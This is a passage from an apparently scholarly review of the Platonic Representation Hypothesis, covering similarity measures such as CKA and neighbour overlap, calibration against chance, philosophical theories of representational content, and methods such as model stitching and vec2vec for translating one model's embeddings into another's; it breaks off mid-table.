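Suppose that beaches, the sea and offices each make up a tenth of all observations. Chance would then make a beach and the sea one pair in a hundred. If they actually make up five in a hundred, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If the sea and an office make up only one pair in 500, their PMI is about −1.6. Under certain conditions, the best solution for a contrastive learner is to make the dot product of two activation patterns equal to the PMI of the observations, plus a constant:

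f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Huh and colleagues then imagine a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description that no other event shares. Pictures of two events would occur together exactly as often as their descriptions, so the two pairs would have the same PMI. A network trained on the pictures and another trained on the descriptions would therefore have the same dot products, apart from the constant.

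Their distances would match exactly, since the squared distance between two patterns is

|f(a) − f(b)|² = f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2f(a) · f(b)

and the constant cancels out. Laakso and Cottrell's distance correlation between the two networks would be 1, although one has never seen a word and the other has never seen a picture.

Colour provides a partial check using real data. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those with a high PMI were close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between their representations in two language models. Both layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look about equally different to people. As with the hues in Townsend's networks, the result may be partly due to the smoothness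 of colour, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface.

The argument does not directly cover most large language models, because they learn by predicting the next word rather than by contrastive learning. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive models also learn co-occurrence, but the training method seems to matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested a 109-million-parameter text model that learns by predicting representations instead of words. It scored 0.184 on agreement with vision models, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a next-word predictor about 660 times its size. A model can therefore agree more closely with vision models without being larger or more capable overall.

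### What one kind of data leaves out

Real pictures and texts don't correspond one-to-one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and found that language and vision models agreed more when the descriptions were longer.

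Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who advised three of the four team members, thinks their hypothesis is wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that are hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Even if he is right about most data, the experiment could still show that models have similar representations of what pictures and captions both describe, but it would not be evidence of a single representation that contains everything.

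Huh and colleagues also concede that models may be growing alike partly because people build them alike, since researchers often want AI to resemble human thinking and the available hardware favours some designs. They note that a system with one narrow task may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. In 2024 they did not yet see the same convergence in every field, such as robotics. Imperial College London has since reported, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, that seven separately trained models of materials organise the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. Those models all deal with atoms, so the finding does not show whether models converge across different kinds of data.

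### Models with different senses

Churchland expected creatures that live in a common world to develop similar activation spaces, even if their senses differed. Laakso and Cottrell tried to test this with four encodings of colour, but three were already alike. Pixels and words are a much better stand-in for different senses. If a vision model and a language model both place lighthouses near harbours in their activation spaces, they relate the same things in the same way despite sharing no type of input.

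Huh and colleagues draw a comparison with the senses. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise shapes by vision alone. Their hypothesis implies that the person couldn't do so at once but could soon learn to match what they saw to what they knew by touch. They cite a 2011 study in which children born blind quickly acquired this ability after gaining sight.

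Churchland would have trouble with the choice of measure. When the team first used CKA, which uses every pair of inputs, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. On Churchland's theory that similarity matters, because a state's content depends on its position relative to all the others. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also found that convergence was much weaker when the measure required closer agreement on the distances themselves.

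He could revise the theory so that only a state's near neighbours fix its content. This would also help with collateral information, since learning about Guadalajara would change what "Nebraska" means only if Guadalajara became one of its neighbours. But a score of 0.3 still means that seven out of ten neighbours differ, and he would have to say how many neighbours two states must share to count as similar in content.

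As in the colour experiments, the pairing of states comes from outside the networks, here from the people who captioned the pictures.

Models can also be compared with brains, which receive different inputs. If both approach the same representation of reality, more capable models should resemble brains more closely. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis, but the results are mixed. Several studies found that larger models matched brain activity better, but in one the advantage shrank or reversed after a correction for the larger models' extra dimensions. In another, models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Of the 25 studies, 22 tested whether weighted sums of a model's activations could predict brain activity,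 which is possible even when the distances between the model's states differ from those between the brain's.

### From shared structure to the structure of reality

Before asking what the evidence shows about content, it helps to separate several claims that are easy to run together. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five:

- **Shared structure:** representations from different languages and kinds of data have a common structure.
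- **Growing sharing:** the common structure is growing.
- **Accuracy:** the common structure represents the world accurately.
- **Growing accuracy:** it is becoming more accurate.
- **Platonic structure:** it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All of these claims require shared structure. The claims of growing accuracy and Platonic structure also require accuracy, but neither requires that sharing is growing. Ramidi and Scharp defend shared structure, reject Platonic structure, and take no position on the other three, though they agree there is considerable evidence that sharing is growing.

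The caption experiment is relevant to the first two claims. Testing accuracy requires comparing a representation with the world, because two maps copied from the same faulty original match perfectly. The colour study makes such a comparison, but CIELAB describes how colours look to people, so the study supports accuracy about human colour vision more than about light. Better performance on tests is indirect evidence that a model represents the world accurately, since a model that represents it very inaccurately should fail many of them.

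Ramidi and Scharp argue against Platonic structure by pointing out that models also agree about things that don't exist. The word for "dragon" lies near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", may describe our reactions more than the world. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, it feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

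They also use an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. We find "green" the more natural category, but that doesn't show it is fundamental to nature, even if models share it with us.

It is debatable whether Huh and colleagues claimed that models converge on a representation of the actual world. Ramidi and Scharp infer this claim from Huh and colleagues' use of Plato's cave. Huh and colleagues do write that models are recovering "ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave", and they compare their view with the idea that science converges on the truth. But a footnote in their paper allows a much weaker interpretation, on which an "event" is only a label that links observations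 and need not be anything physical. On this interpretation, pictures of dragons and stories about them are just more data with statistics to learn, so the fact that dragons don't exist is a problem only for the stronger claim.

Ramidi and Scharp attribute the convergence to human experience. People who write about a hiking trip use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter those things together, and their photographs contain the same combinations. Texts and pictures have similar patterns because people made both. Ordinary cameras also record only the wavelengths that people can see. This explanation also relies on co-occurrence, but it predicts that models trained on data from a very different species might not agree with ours. The existing experiments can't test this prediction, because people produced or selected nearly all the data.

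### The dog and the horse in bad light

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment is not enough to establish even that two models represent the same thing. They start from what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which is that causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes such as taking a fox for a dog. Suppose a state in a vision model occurs for pictures of dogs, but also for a picture of a horse in bad light. If a state represents whatever it regularly occurs with, this one represents the disjunction "a dog or a horse in bad light", and the model has made no mistake.

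An influential answer, teleosemantics, appeals to function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate or to help the system respond to, and that the state's history determines this function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive because those things were usually flies. The frog's task is therefore to catch flies, and it fails when it catches a small black pellet. Similarly, if training strengthened the vision model's state because it helped the model label dogs correctly, the state represents dogs, and the response to the horse is an error.

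*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics requires the rest of the system to use a state in the right way, as well as the right history. The history requirement also raises a problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like the original, but on a strict version of the theory its thoughts would have no content, because it has no history. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour a later (2018) version of Shea's theory, on which learning and design can also give states their functions. On that version, Swampman's states would acquire content once it began to learn from its successes and failures.

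Alignment scores cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two models both place the badly lit horse among the dogs. Neighbour overlap counts this as agreement, and the score would be the same whether both models had mistaken a horse for a dog or correctly represented "a dog or a horse in bad light". We could not distinguish these cases even with a perfect score of 1, because the score depends only on the positions of the states, not on what the training rewarded or what the later layers do with the states.

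Landau and Keren also connect the disjunction problem with Gröger and colleagues' argument that large models can look similar by chance. The two problems are separate, though, because ruling out chance agreement would still not tell us whether the shared state means "dog".

If a model's function determines what it represents, even models with matching geometries could represent different things. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and many are then trained further to give helpful and honest answers. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard about it yet. A model trained only to predict words would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would still write that, but a model trained to give true answers would fail if it gave the same answer. The first model may therefore represent only which words go together, while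 a vision model with a similar geometry represents what things look like.

Williams allows that a model may use a representation of the world to predict words, and he proposes testing this by changing the model's internal geometry. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney. An experimenter could push the model's states towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the pairs most common in texts, and see which change improves its performance more. He describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' states for cities away from their true locations, and the models became worse at naming the right country. This suggests that the models used the geometry, but the team did not run the corresponding test with the statistics of text.

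None of this counts against the more modest reading of the hypothesis, which Landau and Keren accept as possible. On this reading, different models learn similar statistics from their data, and "representation" has its usual engineering meaning of an internal encoding. That claim doesn't depend on a theory of content, just as we can find that two thermometers rise and fall together without deciding what their readings mean. It also has practical consequences. For example, Huh and colleagues suggest that training on pictures should improve language models, and that converting one model's states into another's should be easy.

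Anyone making the modest claim still has to specify which statistics the models share. PMI is an exact answer, but Huh and colleagues present it as only one candidate, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Even with the statistics specified, the modest claim would not be enough for Churchland, because his theory is about representational content.

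## Testing the convergence claim against chance, sample size and choice of measure

Two unrelated models can get a similarity score above zero, so a score has to be compared with what chance would produce. In 2026 several teams re-examined the evidence that vision and language models are converging. They studied many of the same models, often with the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, but reached different conclusions. Gröger and colleagues opened the dispute by showing that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger.

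### Scores that grow with width and depth

CKA can be high even when two layers contain only independent random numbers. In a wide layer, random patterns are almost at right angles to one another, so the table of dot products has large values where an input is paired with itself and values near zero elsewhere. The two layers' tables therefore match, which makes CKA high. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which every input is equally unrelated to every other in both layers and CKA is exactly 1.

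When layers are narrow, the CKA expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of units per layer and n is the number of inputs. For random numbers with the same spread in every unit, it is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment, their models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times it. Activations in trained models are less evenly spread than random numbers, which lowers their chance scores, but wider models still score higher by chance.

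Width hardly affects neighbour overlap. If each network's k neighbours were chosen at random from the other n − 1 inputs, the expected overlap would be k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,001, this is 0.01, however many units the layers have.

Depth matters when researchers compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144. If the chance scores average μ and vary by about σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

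μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where C is a constant. Gröger and colleagues also made artificial models out of random numbers. The best CKA between two of them rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, although the models had nothing in common.

### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Calibration corrects a score by the scores that the same models get when their inputs are paired at random. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues deals with width and depth together because it repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers:

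1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption belongs to a random picture. Use the same shuffle in all layers, recalculate every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times, and arrange the 200 shuffled scores and s in ascending order. At the usual 5 per cent level, the threshold τ is the 191st of these 201 scores.
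4. If s is above τ, rescale it with the formula below. Otherwise set the calibrated score to 0.

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

The correction leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged, but it can remove most of a CKA score while barely changing a neighbour overlap. With invented figures, it lowers a CKA of 0.6 to 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5, and a neighbour overlap of 0.16 to 0.14 when the threshold is 0.02.

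Shuffling the photographs shows how much agreement chance can produce, but it doesn't detect confounds. The network that learned to look for a single pixel would still match an ordinary network after calibration, because shuffling removes that match just as it would remove a genuine one.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration procedure to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity score, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs, but still depends on their distances, showed no agreement after calibration. The models agreed increasingly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

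Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. Calibration removed much of the evidence for global convergence, but this doesn't prove that the models' overall geometries are unrelated.

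### Neighbours among 15 million pictures

If a collection contains only three pictures of cars, almost any two models will place them next to each other, because no other picture is as similar. In a much larger collection, a vision model might place a picture of a car next to others taken from the same angle, while a language model places its caption next to captions about the same make of car.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still share neighbours in larger collections. The team, which included Alexei Efros, a critic of the hypothesis, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures but searched for each one's neighbours among up to 15 million others. Between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters, the overlap for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour it fell from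 0.058 to 0.001, and most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates the team had failed to remove.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million here. But Koepke and colleagues argue that this is not enough for convergence, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections, so the measure doesn't necessarily fall close to zero as a collection grows.

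The agreement between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred pictures. The original experiment used about the same proportion, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods that still showed agreement after calibration were never very local. In their view, the models agree on broad categories, and the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues still found after calibration reflects the same coarse structure.

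Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured how quickly agreement disappears at finer scales. As they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures, keeping k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for vision and language, by about a seventh for two vision models, and hardly at all for two copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Overlap due to chance alone would halve with each doubling. The overlap falls at least partly because keeping k fixed in a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, as Koepke and colleagues also recognise, but the rate depends on how alike the models are.

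Koepke and colleagues then compared distances directly, using captions of various lengths and photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They expressed each score as a percentage of the agreement between two vision models. Between vision and language models, CKA reached 83 to 92 per cent, but a rank correlation of all the distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. CKA depends mainly on the few directions along which activations vary most, so it can be high even when the models agree only on the main divisions. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

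One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Within single categories, the rank correlation between vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the standard for vision models, a larger share than across all the pictures. If the models shared only coarse structure, the share should be lower within categories. The contrast between coarse agreement and fine disagreement is therefore less clear on ImageNet than in the search for neighbours. In an earlier summary, Koepke and colleagues wrote that models of different kinds of data may learn "equally rich representations of the world, just not the same one".

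### Trees that agree where distances do not

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that this comparison changes two things at once. It adds the missing combination, a global measure that ignores distances, built from spanning trees.

A minimum spanning tree connects all the points using links with the smallest possible total length. It is built by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any between points that are already connected. Suppose A, B, C and D lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6 in one network. The tree links A to B, C to D, and B to C. In a second network, the points lie at 0, 1, 50 and 51. The gap between B and C is about twelve times as wide, but the tree has the same links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that the two networks'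 trees have in common, which here is 1.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models had more links in common than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The study concluded that the global pattern of connections converges too. It then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

w = exp(−|ln d − ln d′| / t)

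Here d and d′ are the link's lengths in the two models after adjustment for overall size, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. A length difference of 10 per cent gives a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and close to zero at t = 0.01.

| Strictness t | Neighbour overlap kept | Spanning-tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

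Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter test lowers the weight of every imperfect match. It is more important that the rise with model size also flattened. The figures for neighbours also allow a rough estimate of how much the lengths differ. They are close to what we would expect if the logarithms of the lengths differed by 0.16 on average, with small differences more common than large ones. That is a difference of about 17 per cent in length, so few shared links could be accurate enough for the strictest test in the table. But 17 per cent may still be a large difference if most of an input's neighbours lie at similar distances.

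Spanning-tree overlap is weak evidence of global agreement. Across the 204 pairs of models, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every minimum spanning tree links each point to its nearest neighbour, as with A and B or C and D in the example. Only the link from B to C depends on the larger arrangement. In the vision and language models they compared, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance in at least 93 per cent of cases, but the team could not establish that this agreement grows with size.

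### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions largely because they use different criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if any two networks that meet the first must also meet the second. For example, agreement on the proportions of all distances is stronger than agreement on their order.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, build their measures entirely on order. Their triplet measure concerns comparisons such as whether A lies closer to B than to C, and they prove a formal equivalence between it and agreement about neighbours. The criteria in the dispute can be arranged from strongest to weakest:

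| Two networks must agree on | Where the criterion appears |
|---|---|
| Every distance | The Platonic hypothesis, for idealised learners |
| Every distance, apart from overall size | A perfect CKA |
| The order of all distances | A perfect rank correlation |
| Each input's ranking of the others | Comparisons of triplets |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | A perfect neighbour overlap |

Two networks that order all distances the same way also have the same spanning tree. But matching trees and matching neighbours are separate criteria, and neither implies the other, since two networks can have the same tree and different neighbours, or the same neighbours and different trees. Criteria ordered by strength in this way form a lattice if, for any two of them, there is a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest criterion that both imply. On this account, the Platonic hypothesis is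 a claim about the strongest criterion, while its main evidence comes from some of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues tested whether 136 pairs of vision and language models put all distances in the same order and differ only in how much they stretch them. They first fitted a straight line that predicts one model's squared distances from the other's, then allowed any curve that preserves the order. The curve explained at most about a tenth of a per cent more of the discrepancy, so the models differ in which distances are larger, not just in their scale.

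Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which its activations are spread. If the variances along the directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

and the average CKA under random pairing is √(D × D′)/(n − 1), where D and D′ belong to the two layers. Two layers with effective dimensions of 100 have a chance CKA of about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs.

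When one calibrates the maximum over layers, the threshold mostly reflects the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that matched best. For example, a small model with a best CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 has a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model with a best CKA of 0.35 scores only 0.19 if another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.20. The larger model then looks less similar, although the chance level of its matching layer may be no higher than the small model's.

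Shi and colleagues found similar effects in real families of language models. The trends below are rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal for LLaMA-1 is striking, but it rests on only three model sizes, and three sizes would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. When the team fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

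The mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it still fell to −0.88. They also found that preparing the data differently could reverse the trends with model size, even for neighbour overlap, which is robust to calibration. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they limited extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without that step, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

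Another remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and averages zero when inputs are paired at random. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. Debiased CKA gives good evidence that language models share a global geometry. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word. Across five families of language models, the arrangement of these directions for 1,456 words had a debiased CKA of 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Agreement within a family rose with model size only up to about one billion parameters.

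### Newer models and better captions

The original trend might also have ended as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, some of which surpassed the strongest model of the 2024 study on at least one test. These newer models did not continue the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less well than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary word prediction.

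Herbst and colleagues attribute some of this levelling-off to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often give little information about the picture. The trend they found with detailed captions did not change after calibration. When they had a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation with MMLU scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, and they suggest that captions have to be clean and visually informative. However, they used ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, so their trend applies to the coarse scale at which Koepke and colleagues also find agreement.

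They also compared these scores with those of models trained to match pictures with captions, a plausible upper limit because such models represent both in one shared space. With the detailed captions, separately trained vision and language models had a higher overlap than CLIP and SigLIP 2, two well-known models of this kind. Only a newer one, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored higher than the separately trained models. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore fairly high for models trained on two different kinds of data.

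The agreement also occupies a small part of each space. Most of the overlap on the Wikipedia pairs remained when Herbst and colleagues kept only the 100 or so directions along which activations vary most. The full language spaces have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. A language model could represent a great deal that has no counterpart in a vision model, and the overlap score would hardly change.

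### Why models might share neighbours but not distances

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation. It assumes that a model represents each thing much as a sparse autoencoder would, as a weighted sum of a few directions, one for each of the thing's attributes. All models receive things with the same attributes, but their weights differ. If the directions lie almost at right angles, the dot product of two things depends mainly on the attributes they share:

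f(a) · f(b) ≈ sum over shared attributes of (weight in a × weight in b)

Suppose a lighthouse, a harbour beacon, a church and a carrot have four attributes each. The lighthouse shares three with the beacon, including being a tower, only that one with the church, and none with the carrot. In a model where every attribute has a weight of 0.5, the lighthouse's dot products are 0.75 with the beacon, 0.25 with the church and 0 with the carrot. In another model, where being a tower has a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes about 0.41, they are 0.83, 0.49 and 0. The beacon is the lighthouse's nearest neighbour in both models, but the distance from the lighthouse to the church is 1.22 in the first and 1.01 in the second.

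The study supports the account with results from sparse autoencoders trained on different models. The lists of active features for each input often matched better across models than the original activations did. Common words also had more similar representations across models than rare ones, as expected if a model estimates a word's attributes more accurately from more examples. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show that differences in weights cause the disagreement about distances.

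It also gives another reason why wide models look alike. With more dimensions, the directions for different attributes can lie closer to right angles and interfere less with one another. Some of the advantage of wide models would then be genuine rather than due to chance. But calibration should preserve genuine agreement, because shuffling the inputs removes that agreement, so this account can't by itself explain why so much of the CKA trend vanished.

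Shi and colleagues propose a different cause, the training goal. They proved that in a simplified model, two contrastive learners with different goals agree on the order of all distances but not on their proportions. When they tested real image networks, however, those trained with the two goals disagreed even about neighbours. It remains unclear why real models share neighbours.

### A theory of content without shared distances

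Churchland's theory requires enough agreement between existing networks for their states to be similar in content. It doesn't require agreement to grow with capability, which is what most of the dispute is about. One result from Koepke and colleagues is favourable to him. They averaged the points for each ImageNet category, which gives Churchland's prototype points, and compared the distances between these averages. The rank correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, while the lowest between any two vision models was 0.94. Townsend's small face networks had reached only 0.07 in a similar comparison. Vision and language models therefore agree considerably on which categories are alike, as well as on which pictures belong together.

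The captions may exaggerate the agreement. They were written by Gemini, a model trained on pictures as well as text, and a caption that names the object gives the language model the object's category directly. The correlation was also lower for individual pictures, at about 0.55. Churchland could accept that a vision model and a language model have fairly similar concepts of a dog but less similar representations of a particular dog.

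If he compared neighbours instead of distances, he would face a new difficulty, because a state's neighbours depend on which other states one counts. A car's neighbours in two models may be much the same among 1,024 pictures but almost entirely different among 15 million, although neither model has changed. A theory that counts a fixed number of neighbours would therefore imply that two people's concepts become less alike merely because both people encounter more things. Counting the nearest 1 per cent avoids this, but at that scale the agreement concerns broad categories, and Shea's clusters could explain that agreement without appealing to relative position.

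If Churchland relied on shared neighbours instead of distances, he would also lose some of the explanations that made distances attractive. Shared neighbours can explain why two networks both treat orange as similar to red, but not why both treat orange as much more similar to red than purple is. They cannot explain degrees of typicality either.

*Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging but argues that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis is purely relational. This fits Churchland's view that content depends on relations. But Newman's objection still applies, because a pattern of neighbours is no better than a pattern of distances at identifying what it represents.

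## Translating the states of one model into those of another

A high similarity score doesn't show that one model could use another's states. To test this more directly, a researcher can translate a state of one model into a state of another, then check whether the second model, or a tool built for it, can use the result. This test is also relevant to the dispute over meaning, since Fodor and Lepore start from the ordinary idea that good translations preserve meaning.

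### Stitching and fixed anchors

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. In this method, a researcher trains a small map to join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, keeping the weights of both networks fixed. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures success by the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the last layers.

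The map needs some freedom, because plugging one network straight into another fails even if they differ only in the order of their units. With too much freedom, the stitched network could learn the task afresh. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a simple linear map. Stitching together image networks trained from different random weights lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching together networks trained with and without labels lowered it by at most about 5 points, although their CKA similarity scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. When the first layers came from an untrained network, the loss of accuracy was large, especially at later layers, so the map alone did not account for the stitched networks' accuracy.

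Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did without a trained map. They chose a set of anchor inputs and described every other state x by its cosine similarity to the anchors' states, a₁ to aₖ:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

In an invented example, the anchors are pictures of a cat, a tree and a car, which one network places at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A dog at (0.8, 0.6) then has the description (0.8, 0.6, 0). A second network has the same arrangement, turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with the cat at (0, 2), the tree at (−2, 0), the car at (−1.6, −1.2) and the dog at (−1.2, 1.6). The dog's coordinates are different, but its description is still (0.8, 0.6, 0), so a classifier that receives descriptions instead of coordinates can work with either network.

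Moschella and colleagues tried this on two older models that assign each word a point. With 300 anchor words, the average cosine similarity between the two models' states for the same word rose from 0.01 to 0.86. They also trained a classifier to tell positive English product reviews from negative ones, then connected it to a Spanish language model. The classifier scored 90 out of 100 on English reviews and 83 on Spanish ones, but only 44 on Spanish ones when it received the Spanish model's ordinary coordinates. It scored only 66 with a Japanese model.

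Relative representations come close to putting Churchland's later theory into practice, because they replace a state's coordinates with its relations to other states. But both models must receive the same anchors, or anchors that someone has matched, such as a review and its translation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), an account of the method, keeps this requirement. The anchors therefore serve the same purpose as the stimuli that Laakso and Cottrell used to pair the states of their colour networks.

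### Translation without matched examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings between models without anchors. Text embeddings are the points that a model assigns to whole texts so that a search program can find similar ones. The researchers imagine someone who has obtained a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. This person knows only that the texts are in English, and can use a different embedding model.

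vec2vec passes every embedding through a shared latent space, an intermediate space meant to hold the same point for a text whichever model it came from. Each model has an input adapter (A₁ or A₂) and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂), and both models use the same central network T. Translating an embedding x from the first model to the second, and returning it to the first model's own space, are then

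F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x)))

with F₂ and R₂ for the other direction. Jha and colleagues trained these parts on a million passages for each model, drawn from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The two sets did not overlap, so the translator never received the same passage from both models. Training imposes four requirements:

1. Translated embeddings should look like real ones. Additional networks learn to tell the two apart, and the translator learns to make them fail. Others try to tell which model a point in the shared space came from.
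2. An embedding that returns to its own space should be unchanged, so training reduces |R₁(x) − x|².
3. An embedding translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged, so training reduces |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|².
4. The dot products between translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

The first three requirements allow systematic mistakes. A translator could meet them while turning the embedding of every text about cooking into a plausible embedding of a text about football, and the reverse, then undoing the swap on the way back. The fourth requirement rules out this swap if cooking and football are related differently to other topics. When translating from GTE to GTR, two of the models tested, vec2vec ranked the right text first 91 per cent of the time. This fell to zero when Jha and colleagues dropped the third requirement, the fourth, or the comparison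 in the shared space.

For the main test they translated embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest real embedding among 8,192 candidates from the second model.

| Translation | Cosine similarity to the right embedding | Right text ranked first | Right text ranked first without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0% |
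| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |

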